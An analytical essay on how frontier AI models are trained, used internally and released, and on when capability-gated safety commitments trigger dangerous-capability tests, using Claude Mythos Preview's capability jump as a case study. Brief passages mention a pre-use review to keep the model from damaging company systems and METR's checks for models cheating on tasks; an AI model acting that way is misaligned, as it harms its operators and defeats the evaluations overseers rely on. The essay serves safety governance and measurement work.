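# Stepwise AI model releases and the timing of capability-based safety commitments

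## How a frontier model is trained, used inside the company and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the highest reached so far. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each new model takes months of work, so ability at the frontier rises in steps. Several of these companies have promised to add safeguards to a model, or to hold it back, once it can do certain dangerous things, such as help an amateur build a biological weapon. To keep that promise, a company has to notice that a model can do one of these things and then needs time to put the safeguards in place. Meanwhile, its own staff may already be using the model every day.

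### From training run to public release

Work on a model starts with pretraining, the main training run, in which a neural network learns to predict text from a very large body of data. The run takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, and at this stage only the training staff can use the model. During the run they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. Each checkpoint is a working model that staff can load and test, and a thief who obtained the file could run it too.

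Further training, or post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests. This stage keeps producing new checkpoints, which can differ a good deal in ability. The company also gives access to its safety testers and sometimes to a few outside groups under contract. Testers often want a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, because they learn little about what a model could do when it refuses to answer.

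Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Its *System Card* (2026), a long report of test results released with the model, describes early signs during training of very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wide internal use, to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. The company had not done this for any earlier model. Staff got an early version on 24 February.

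Internal use means that a company's employees use a model that the public may not know exists to write code, run experiments and build its successor. Companies have a strong incentive to start early. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they estimated that they were roughly four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of widely spread answers).

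On 7 April, six weeks after its staff got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic released the model only to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Outside testers already had access, including government bodies and two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI. Anthropic made the system card public. It limited the release because of the model's hacking skills, and noted that its formal safety policy had not required this.

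Mythos Preview never reached the last stage, public release. By late June, Anthropic (2026) had introduced a newer model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the one for general use, and according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it places unprecedented limits on what users can do.

One model name can cover several checkpoints. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the much stronger April version that partners received. It suggests that confusion between the two may explain part of a public argument over how good the model was. The same confusion can make a safety test misleading, since a result for one checkpoint may be badly out of date for the next.

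### Capability-gated commitments

A capability-gated commitment is a promise to apply given safeguards, or to stop, once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. The idea came from ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It set out its version in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023) on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's own policy took effect. Anthropic (2023) modelled its commitments on the framework that ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano were developing, and credited ARC Evals in the announcement with originating it.

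The developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if necessary to have them ready in time. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, explained these if-then commitments for a general audience in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

One of the weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, is an example. The "if" is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. The "then" is a set of protections. Classifiers, which are separate filters, screen what users ask and what the model answers, and only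 trusted users can get an exemption. The company keeps looking for jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's refusals, and pays outsiders who find them. It also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

ARC Evals had also used a bioweapons example, in which the protections had to hold against users both inside and outside the company. A developer that could not ensure this would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. One that could not keep the weights safe would have to stop developing further models of that kind until it could. Anthropic's first policy also covered more than release. Its table of safety levels had one column for the measures needed just to store a model's weights and another for "internal/external use", and the company promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security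 in place.

METR's argument for such policies was that people who think catastrophe is near and people who doubt it can accept the same commitment, because it demands little if the dangerous ability never appears. Security and safety teams can also use the commitment to see what they must have ready. METR acknowledged that tests might miss a dangerous ability or constantly raise false alarms, and that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It proposed an escape clause to deal with careless rivals. A company could carry on if it judged the risk from others unacceptable and had run out of other ways to prevent it, but it would have to tell its staff, its board and the state that its own work was no longer safe.

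Anthropic acted on the worry about rivals in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that its staff got Mythos Preview. The policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, which includes the classifiers and the other weapons protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy keeps changing, and version 3.4 (2026) took effect on 8 July, so what the company has promised on a given day depends on which version was in force. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, such policies served as a foundation for state laws in California and New York and for the EU AI Act.

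A company that waits for clear proof that a model has crossed the threshold will probably act late. The Carnegie Endowment primer explains that most tests are easier than the real dangerous task. A low score can therefore show that a model is still some way below the threshold, but a high score does little to show that it has crossed it. To act in time, companies can set a warning level, a lower level of ability at which they start to respond. The distance between the warning level and the threshold is the safety buffer. An evaluation trigger is the event that obliges a company to test a model. It can be a date, an increase in training compute, the start of internal use or a release.

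Safeguard lead time, the time a company needs to put a safeguard in place once it knows that it must, can be long. In a statement that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic said that several of its teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of having the next level of protections ready when its models needed them. Under Google DeepMind's early framework, if a model reached the test level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or add other protections such as more precise tests.

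### Two yardsticks: the capabilities index and the time horizon

Measuring how big a step is, or how far a company's internal model is ahead of its public one, requires a common scale. Single benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) work poorly because, as Epoch AI points out, models reach the top of most of them within one to three years. Epoch AI therefore combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty using models tested on more than one of them, and a model gets a higher ECI by doing well on the harder ones.

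The method behind it, item response theory, comes from the scoring of human exams. It places models and benchmarks on the same line. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is a number that sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Well above that point the score flattens out near 100%, which is why an easy benchmark says almost nothing about a strong model.

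Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5, from April 2026, at about 158, eight points above GPT-5, from August 2025. The two models' confidence intervals overlap slightly (146 to 158 for GPT-5 and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5), so a difference of a point or two between models means very little.

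Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The company can therefore score a model that nobody outside has seen. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, and Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because few models and tests appear in both datasets. It also found few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so that model's score has wide error bars.

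Both indices have a deeper weakness, which is that equal gains in score may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size like those of the Celsius scale. ECI also measures general ability, so a model could gain little on it and still cross a threshold for one dangerous skill.

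The time horizon has more natural units. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for a task that a model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits the same kind of S-shaped curve as above, using the logarithm of human time instead of difficulty. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

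A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

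Time horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also depend on the type of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. The rate at which horizons double appears more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the method, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples are not equally difficult, since going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5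 hours.

By May 2026 the models had exceeded the range that METR's test could measure well, and METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented a new version of the test in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended. METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment by asking them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

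A large jump on either scale is a good reason to test a model for dangerous skills immediately, but it can't replace those tests because neither scale measures how much a model could help with weapons. A full time-horizon measurement also takes METR at least one to two weeks, mostly because of restarts and checks for cheating, and a company can give its staff a new checkpoint sooner than that.

### The timing problem in one invented example

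Suppose a company tests its models for one dangerous skill, with the capability threshold at 100 points and the warning level at 90. The safeguard lead time is ten weeks. On 15 January the company runs its half-yearly test, and the newest checkpoint scores 82, so no safeguard is due. Training continues, and on 10 February it produces a checkpoint that would score 105 if tested. The company plans to have staff start using that checkpoint on 2 March and to release it on 1 June.

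What happens next depends on the event to which the company has tied its promise.

| Promise tied to | Company learns of the 105 | Staff use without safeguards | Public use without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The half-yearly test | 15 July | 2 March to 15 July | 1 June to 15 July |
| The start of internal use | 2 March | None | None |
| Public release | 18 May | 2 March to 27 July | None |

If the company only has to test every six months, it keeps its commitment even though the public uses the model without safeguards for six weeks. If it has to test before release, it learns on 18 May that the model needs safeguards, starts work on them and releases the model eight weeks late. This protects the public, but staff still use the model without safeguards for 21 weeks because the commitment does not cover internal use. Testing before internal use protects both groups. Staff must then wait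 until 11 May for a tool they want in March, but the June release can go ahead as planned.

Even then, the weights are exposed, because the file has existed since 10 February and the stronger security takes effect 90 days later. To close that gap, the company would have to make a promise that covers storage, as Anthropic's first policy did, and test new checkpoints during training.

Six weeks passed between wide staff use of Mythos Preview and its restricted release. A hypothetical company that needed ten weeks to prepare its safeguards, and started on the first day of internal use, would have finished four weeks after that release.

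The problem in the example arises because the score jumped 23 points in under four weeks. If the score had risen by two points a month instead, the model would have scored 91 on the day of release and 94 on the July test. That is above the warning level and about three months before the threshold, which would have left enough time for the ten weeks of work. Whether testing every six months is enough therefore depends on how much the score rises between checkpoints.

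## Measuring how large the capability steps are

The company in the invented example got into trouble because its model gained 23 points between two tests. A chart of real models can look just as steep, for several reasons. Ability may really have jumped because a company trained a much larger model or found a better training method. It may instead have grown steadily inside the company while the public saw only occasional releases. Some tests also make a gradual gain look sudden.

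If capability appears to rise in steps only because models are released at intervals, a company that tests its checkpoints every few weeks will see the gradual rise and get its warning in time. But if capability itself jumps, a model can pass both the warning level and the threshold before the next test, even when tests are frequent.

### Why progress can look like a staircase

Even if ability grows at a constant rate, longer gaps between releases produce larger steps. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of frontier models since 2022 into three eras, in which the average gap between frontier releases was 213, 120 and 51 days. The third era began in late 2025, and its figure counts OpenAI and Anthropic together. If ability had grown at a steady 15.5 points a year throughout, which was roughly Anthropic's pace until early 2026 on its own index,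 the AECI, those gaps alone would have produced steps of about 9, 5 and 2 points. Company staff would have seen each step before the public did. OpenAI released GPT-4, for instance, 218 days after it finished training the model.

Cloutier and colleagues nevertheless think that some steps were real. They date one to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model built to reason at length before answering, and earlier benchmarks became too easy to be useful. Other releases, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, were hardly steps, because OpenAI made them to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4 rather than smarter.

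A bigger training run does not always bring a visible jump. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen a reasonable case for models reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. By then, several companies had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and none had produced a very large jump.

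A small improvement in a model can produce a large jump in its test score when a task has many parts and the model gets credit only for finishing. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones" with 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes the attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the attack about half the time, so a modest gain in reliability makes a nearly useless attacker dangerous. *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter post, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this simulation, in at least one of ten attempts. The post finds some of the cyber results consistent with the model being either exactly on trend or several months ahead.

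Anthropic's own cyber tests show how much the apparent size of a step depends on the test. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known software flaws from a description, the score rose from 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview, which looks like ordinary progress. Anthropic also had both models try to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, which makes it look like a new kind of model.

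If the danger is a working attack, a company has to prepare for a sudden rise in working attacks like the one in the Firefox result, even if the underlying skills improved smoothly. The result should therefore not be dismissed as an artefact of the scoring.

The software around a model can also affect its measured capability. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model has to make a piece of chip code run faster. With the standard scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work), Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up and Mythos Preview a 399-fold one. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up. On this task, changing the scaffold increased the speed-up more than switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview did.

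### The jump to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the models' AECI scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161. At the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, this 8-point gain would have taken 8 / 15.5 = 0.52 years, or about six months, but it took two. At that pace, Anthropic would have gained between two and three points in those two months.

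To measure the change of pace, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its best models' scores over time before a chosen model (the breakpoint) and another to the scores after it. The speed-up is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got speed-ups between 1.86 and about 4.3.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
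|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The earlier pace is almost the same in both rows. The later pace more than doubles because the same jump is spread over a shorter period, not because the jump is larger. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, so a line that starts there covers about four and a half months, more than half of which was ordinary progress. A line that starts at Opus 4.6 covers only the two months of the jump.

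The rate of 67.4 points a year also fits the scores poorly. It implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, while the chart appears to show 8, or roughly three times the old pace. The "over eight months" in the essay's title comes from multiplying two months by 4.28. The essay includes a caveat that its reading of the chart may be off, and a fitted line need not pass through the individual scores. It is safer to describe the gain as about six months of progress in two.

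Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index for each of its past release dates, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. Anthropic was least sure about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look more or less exceptional.

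The cause of the jump affects what to expect from the next model. Anthropic credits specific advances by its human researchers, made without much help from AI, but it keeps the details secret. Outsiders have looked at model size as a possible cause. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* adds that leaked information placed the model in a new tier above Opus. But Greenblatt guesses that its training took about 10^27 operations, roughly in line with the long-run industry trend, so the run may have been large for Anthropic without being unusual for the field.

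Todd considers two other explanations. Models may have started to learn general skills for long tasks, or AI may already have been speeding up Anthropic's research enough to show in the scores. Either would make more jumps likely. Todd finds it more plausible that the score was a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or that the company increased its compute by an amount it can't repeat every few months.

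### The evidence that Mythos Preview was on trend

Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview when Todd was writing, but outsiders had estimated one that fell on the existing trend of Epoch's public index. That estimate might even have been too high. Todd reports that Anthropic set its scale by giving 130 points to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch gives 130 to the original. This inflates Anthropic's numbers, and the conversion to Epoch's scale had not fully corrected for it.

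This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody had run new tests on the model. The technology writer Ramez Naam had used Claude Opus to convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that at least one older model's converted score does not match its public one. Anthropic's chart also compares Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's models, while Epoch's trend includes those of OpenAI and Google. Both charts may be right, because Anthropic had been behind on the public index, and a large step for the company could bring it level with the industry without changing the industry's trend.

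Anthropic's chart is more relevant to safety commitments, because a company makes promises about its own models and needs safeguards ready for its next one, whatever its competitors have released.

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, is better evidence against a general speed-up. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic drew a line through its best models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, within the normal scatter, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. The Opus models had kept improving at their old pace, while Mythos Preview, apparently a larger model, was about five months ahead of it. This fits a one-time gain from model size better than a company-wide acceleration. This comparison can't show whether Mythos Preview sped up later work, because Anthropic must have done most of the work on Opus 4.7 before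 its staff had much use of the stronger model.

### Which date to count from

The claim of "six months of progress in two" depends on the dates as well as the scores. It counts up to the restricted release, not to the start of wide staff use six weeks earlier. Todd notes that if full release had followed a month later, the same gain would have taken three months. The table divides the same 8 points by the time since the release of Opus 4.6.

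| Date used for Mythos Preview | Days since Opus 4.6 | Points a year | Compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide staff use, 24 February | 19 | 154 | 10 times |
| Restricted release, 7 April | 61 | 48 | 3 times |
| Full release a month later (hypothetical) | 91 | 32 | 2 times |

The first row overstates the pace because it compares the day staff got Mythos Preview with the day the public got Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff had presumably also been using before its release. If they had used it for six weeks, as with Mythos Preview, the interval would again be 61 days. With only two weeks, it would be 33 days, and the pace would be nearly six times the old one. The February version of Mythos Preview may also have scored below 161, since Anthropic kept training the model.

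This affects how sudden the step seems to each group, but not how large it is. Cloutier and colleagues assume that training ended in mid-February and count 114 days from then to the release of Fable 5, which the public got instead of the stronger model. Dating steps by public release puts this one in June, more than three months after the company's staff began working with the stronger model.

### A score at the top of the test's range

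METR's time horizon estimate for Mythos Preview leaves the size of the jump uncertain. METR tested an early version of the model during a limited period in March 2026, and The Decoder reports a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the result to its public chart on 8 May, along with its warning about readings above 16 hours.

A test estimates a model's horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time, by finding where success gives way to failure. This test has only about 230 tasks, which METR (2026) describes as ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, too few failures remain to locate its horizon. Models with true horizons of 60 and 600 hours would both complete nearly every task and get similar scores. The score is then only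 a minimum, so subtracting the previous model's score from it gives only a minimum for the size of the step.

Such a result rules out little, as the case of Mythos Preview shows. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons were doubling every three months, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates, an ordinary successor two months later would have reached about 19 hours. Todd expected about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, based on the usual relationship between the AECI and the time horizon, and the essay used a similar method to estimate 87. METR's interval contains both 19 and 40 hours. Its lower end is below the horizon of Opus 4.6, so the measurement alone does not even exclude a decline. Only the 87-hour estimate falls outside the interval, though METR had tested an early version of the model.

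The 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, is easier to measure because it falls on shorter tasks. For Opus 4.6 it was about one hour. Todd suggested watching this figure, and thought that six hours for Mythos Preview would confirm six months of progress in two months. Gentic.news reported that Alex Albert of Anthropic said an early version had reached more than twice the horizon of the next best model. That suggests a substantial step, but METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. A different fit would probably move neighbouring models' horizons in the same direction, so the ratio between them should be more stable than either horizon.

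A new set of harder tasks leaves room to measure stronger models, but its scores can't be compared directly with older ones. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. That is less than Todd had expected of Mythos Preview seven months earlier, but because the two numbers come from different tests, the difference doesn't show that models had got worse or that Todd had been far off.

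### Whether steps have become smaller

The trend over many models is more dependable than any single score. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 110 days. In January 2026, METR had calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days for its whole record and 130.8 days for models since 2023. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found these doubling times robust but did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, which ErnestScribbler warns could change the estimated doubling time.

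Faster growth makes the steps between releases larger, and more frequent releases make them smaller. Comparing the release gaps from Cloutier and colleagues with the doubling times gives a rough idea of which effect has been larger.

| Era | Average gap between releases | Doubling time used | Growth in horizon per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | 213 days | 196.5 days | 2.1 times |
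| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | 120 days | 130.8 days | 1.9 times |
| Agentic, from late 2025 | 51 days | 110 days | 1.4 times |

The gap between releases fell by three quarters while the doubling time fell by less than half, so the average capability step seems to have shrunk. The comparison is rough, since the periods do not match exactly and one company's releases may be further apart than those of two companies together.

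These multiples are only a rough guide to difficulty, but the unevenness Fithian found is mostly below half an hour, so doublings in the current range are more comparable with one another. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, and this objection still applies.

The steps between related models also look small on Anthropic's index. Opus 4.7 scored about three and a half points above Opus 4.6, judging by the fitted line. A chart in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes unnamed internal models as well as public ones. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of the unnamed models share dates with public ones and took them to be different checkpoints of the same models. The two unnamed models differ from their public counterparts by only 1.6 to 1.7 points,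 about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that recent progress has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This suggests that Mythos Preview was more than an isolated jump, and METR argues that a single jump cannot explain the data. dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. With so few models, it is hard to distinguish a jump plus a moderate acceleration from a larger acceleration alone.

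Measurements from everyday work suggest much slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

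Real office work is messier than a benchmark, and some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. The data are a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can replace an employee for three days. They are less reassuring about skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, where the goal is clear and a model can check its own success, much as in METR's tests.

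A company that planned for the average step of late 2026 would expect about four points per release, based on 29 points a year and one release every 51 days, but Mythos Preview brought eight. Planning for the average can seem adequate through months of point releases, until the company finishes a larger model or finds a better way to train one.

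## Choosing when to test for dangerous capabilities

A company that wants warning of a jump like the one to Mythos Preview has to test after the jump and before people start relying on the new model. It can't predict when the jump will happen, so it has to choose in advance what will trigger an evaluation. The main candidates are growth in effective compute, the passage of time, a new checkpoint during training, the start of internal use, and release. The policies of 2023 and 2024 set numerical thresholds for the first two, such as a fourfold growth in compute or a limit of three months. The companies have since dropped most of those thresholds.

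### What each trigger catches and misses

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase as the improvement in a pretrained model's performance that it would get by training its baseline model with K times the compute. If a company doubles its compute and finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on a weighted mix of data from fields relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. It called this measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

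With a compute trigger, the next test comes sooner if the company scales up faster, and nobody has to revise the policy. The trigger can also require a test in the middle of a training run, while there is still time to prepare.

Effective compute is defined on pretrained models, so it misses everything that happens after pretraining. A company can train a model further to use tools, or let it reason for ten times as long on each question, without changing its effective compute. A new scaffold doesn't change it either, even though a scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's result on Anthropic's chip-code task. An average over several fields can also hide a jump in one of them. For example, a model that has become much better at hacking and no better at chemistry might show only moderate growth.

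To cover these gains, Anthropic's policy required a full round of tests once six months' worth of further training and better elicitation (getting the best performance out of a model, for instance with better prompts or software) had accumulated. The company used calendar time because it had no metric for how much such improvements add.

A limit on the time between tests is easy to check and applies whatever the source of the capability gains, but it doesn't adjust to how fast they arrive. If a jump in capability is equally likely on any day between two tests, the company waits half the interval on average for the next test to start, and learns of the jump only when that test is finished. With tests every six months that take a month each, it learns of the jump after four months on average and seven at most. With tests every three months, it learns after two and a half months on average and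 four at most.

The dates of Mythos Preview come close to the worst case for testing only by the calendar. Suppose Anthropic had tested that way and had completed a round on 5 February 2026, the day it released Opus 4.6. Its staff got Mythos Preview 19 days later, and partners received it on 7 April. The next round would have come after both, on 5 May under a three-month rule or 5 August under a six-month rule. Anthropic did in fact test the model before releasing it to partners.

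A fixed testing interval also allows more capability growth between tests as progress speeds up. Anthropic's index rose about 8 points every six months at its old pace, and rises more than 14 at its recent pace.

Testing checkpoints during training gives the earliest warning, before many people can use the model. But a checkpoint that hasn't been through post-training can look much weaker than the assistant the company will make from it. Training also produces too many checkpoints for experts to examine each one, so most of these tests have to be automatic and use few resources.

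A test at the start of internal use is done on a model closer to the finished product, when many employees begin to rely on it and it gets access to the company's systems. But internal use has no sharp beginning, because the training staff use a model before anyone else does. The company may also replace the tested version with a stronger one a few weeks later.

Release is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, because everyone can see the date and whether the company published results. A test at this stage can include the final safeguards and tools. But it comes too late to inform any decisions about internal use before release, and users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

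### How often a compute rule calls for a test

Companies have set their compute rules at two-, four- and sixfold growth. If effective compute grows smoothly by a factor of g each year, a rule that requires a test after every k-fold increase gives

months between tests = 12 × ln(k) / ln(g)

The table uses tenfold growth a year. Its last column assumes that a full round of tests takes a month, roughly the time that Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed.

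| Rule | Time between tests | Share of the year spent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.6 months | 28% |
| Fourfold | 7.2 months | 14% |
| Sixfold | 9.3 months | 11% |

The tenfold figure is an assumption, but a plausible one. In a footnote to its July 2026 policy, Anthropic illustrates a year of ordinary progress with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or ninefold overall. At that rate, a rule that requires a test after every fourfold increase would require one every 7.6 months.

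With growth this smooth, Anthropic's time limit would always have triggered testing before its compute rule did. Effective compute would have to grow more than 16-fold a year to increase fourfold within six months, and more than 256-fold a year to do so within three. The compute rule was useful mainly as a safeguard against a sudden scale-up.

Compute grows suddenly because companies use it in large training runs. For example, a run might last 100 days, use compute at an even rate and end with ten times the effective compute of the last model the company tested. It would match the old model's effective compute on day 10 and reach four times that amount on day 40. The next fourfold increase would be at 16 times, which this run never reaches.

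| Rule | Days on which a test falls due | Growth between the last test and the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 20, 40 and 80 | 1.25 times |
| Fourfold | 40 | 2.5 times |
| Sixfold | 60 | 1.7 times |

The fourfold rule therefore requires one test. If testing takes a month, the company has the result by about day 70, 30 days before the run ends. If the rule applied only to finished models, the company would start testing on day 100 at the earliest, when the model would already be at 2.5 times the threshold.

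A rule that requires tests during a training run has a different gap, because it can leave the finished model untested. The finished model here uses only 2.5 times as much compute as the version tested on day 40, so the compute rule does not require another test. The sixfold rule happens to do better in this case because its only test comes later in the run. Whichever number a company picks, it also needs to test the finished model.

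The marks are less precise in practice than in the table. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of a training run, which improves its performance late in the run. A half-trained checkpoint therefore tends to perform worse than a finished model that used the same compute. Measured by performance, the model would reach the fourfold mark later than day 40, and more of its growth would come after that mark.

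### The numerical rules and their disappearance

The three companies adopted their numerical rules within eight months of each other. All of them had dropped the compute figure by February 2026.

| Policy | Compute trigger | Other trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold | A major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of progress in fine-tuning |
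| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold | Six months |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None | Regular tests, plus tests of models that may show an exceptional gain |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Deployment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | A risk report every three to six months |

If compute grew smoothly at tenfold a year, OpenAI's twofold rule would have required about three tests a year, while the three-month limit at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have required four. Those two companies had therefore promised to test more often than OpenAI, despite their looser compute figures, though Google DeepMind described its numbers as an aim. Its February 2025 framework replaced them with a general intention to test its strongest models regularly, which makes the schedule easier to adapt but harder for outsiders to check.

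Anthropic has given the most detailed account of why it loosened a rule. When it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024, it wrote that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest round of tests three days past the three-month limit, and said its teams had used the extra days to improve their elicitation.

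The same review disclosed that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the first policy required. These shortcomings are more serious than the missed deadline and a better argument for a longer interval. A hurried test that underestimates a model can do more harm than a late one, because the company will act on the result.

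Anthropic judged the missing buffer a minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but it said it might later need quantitative predictions. The eight-point jump to Mythos Preview came sixteen months later, after Anthropic had also dropped the compute trigger.

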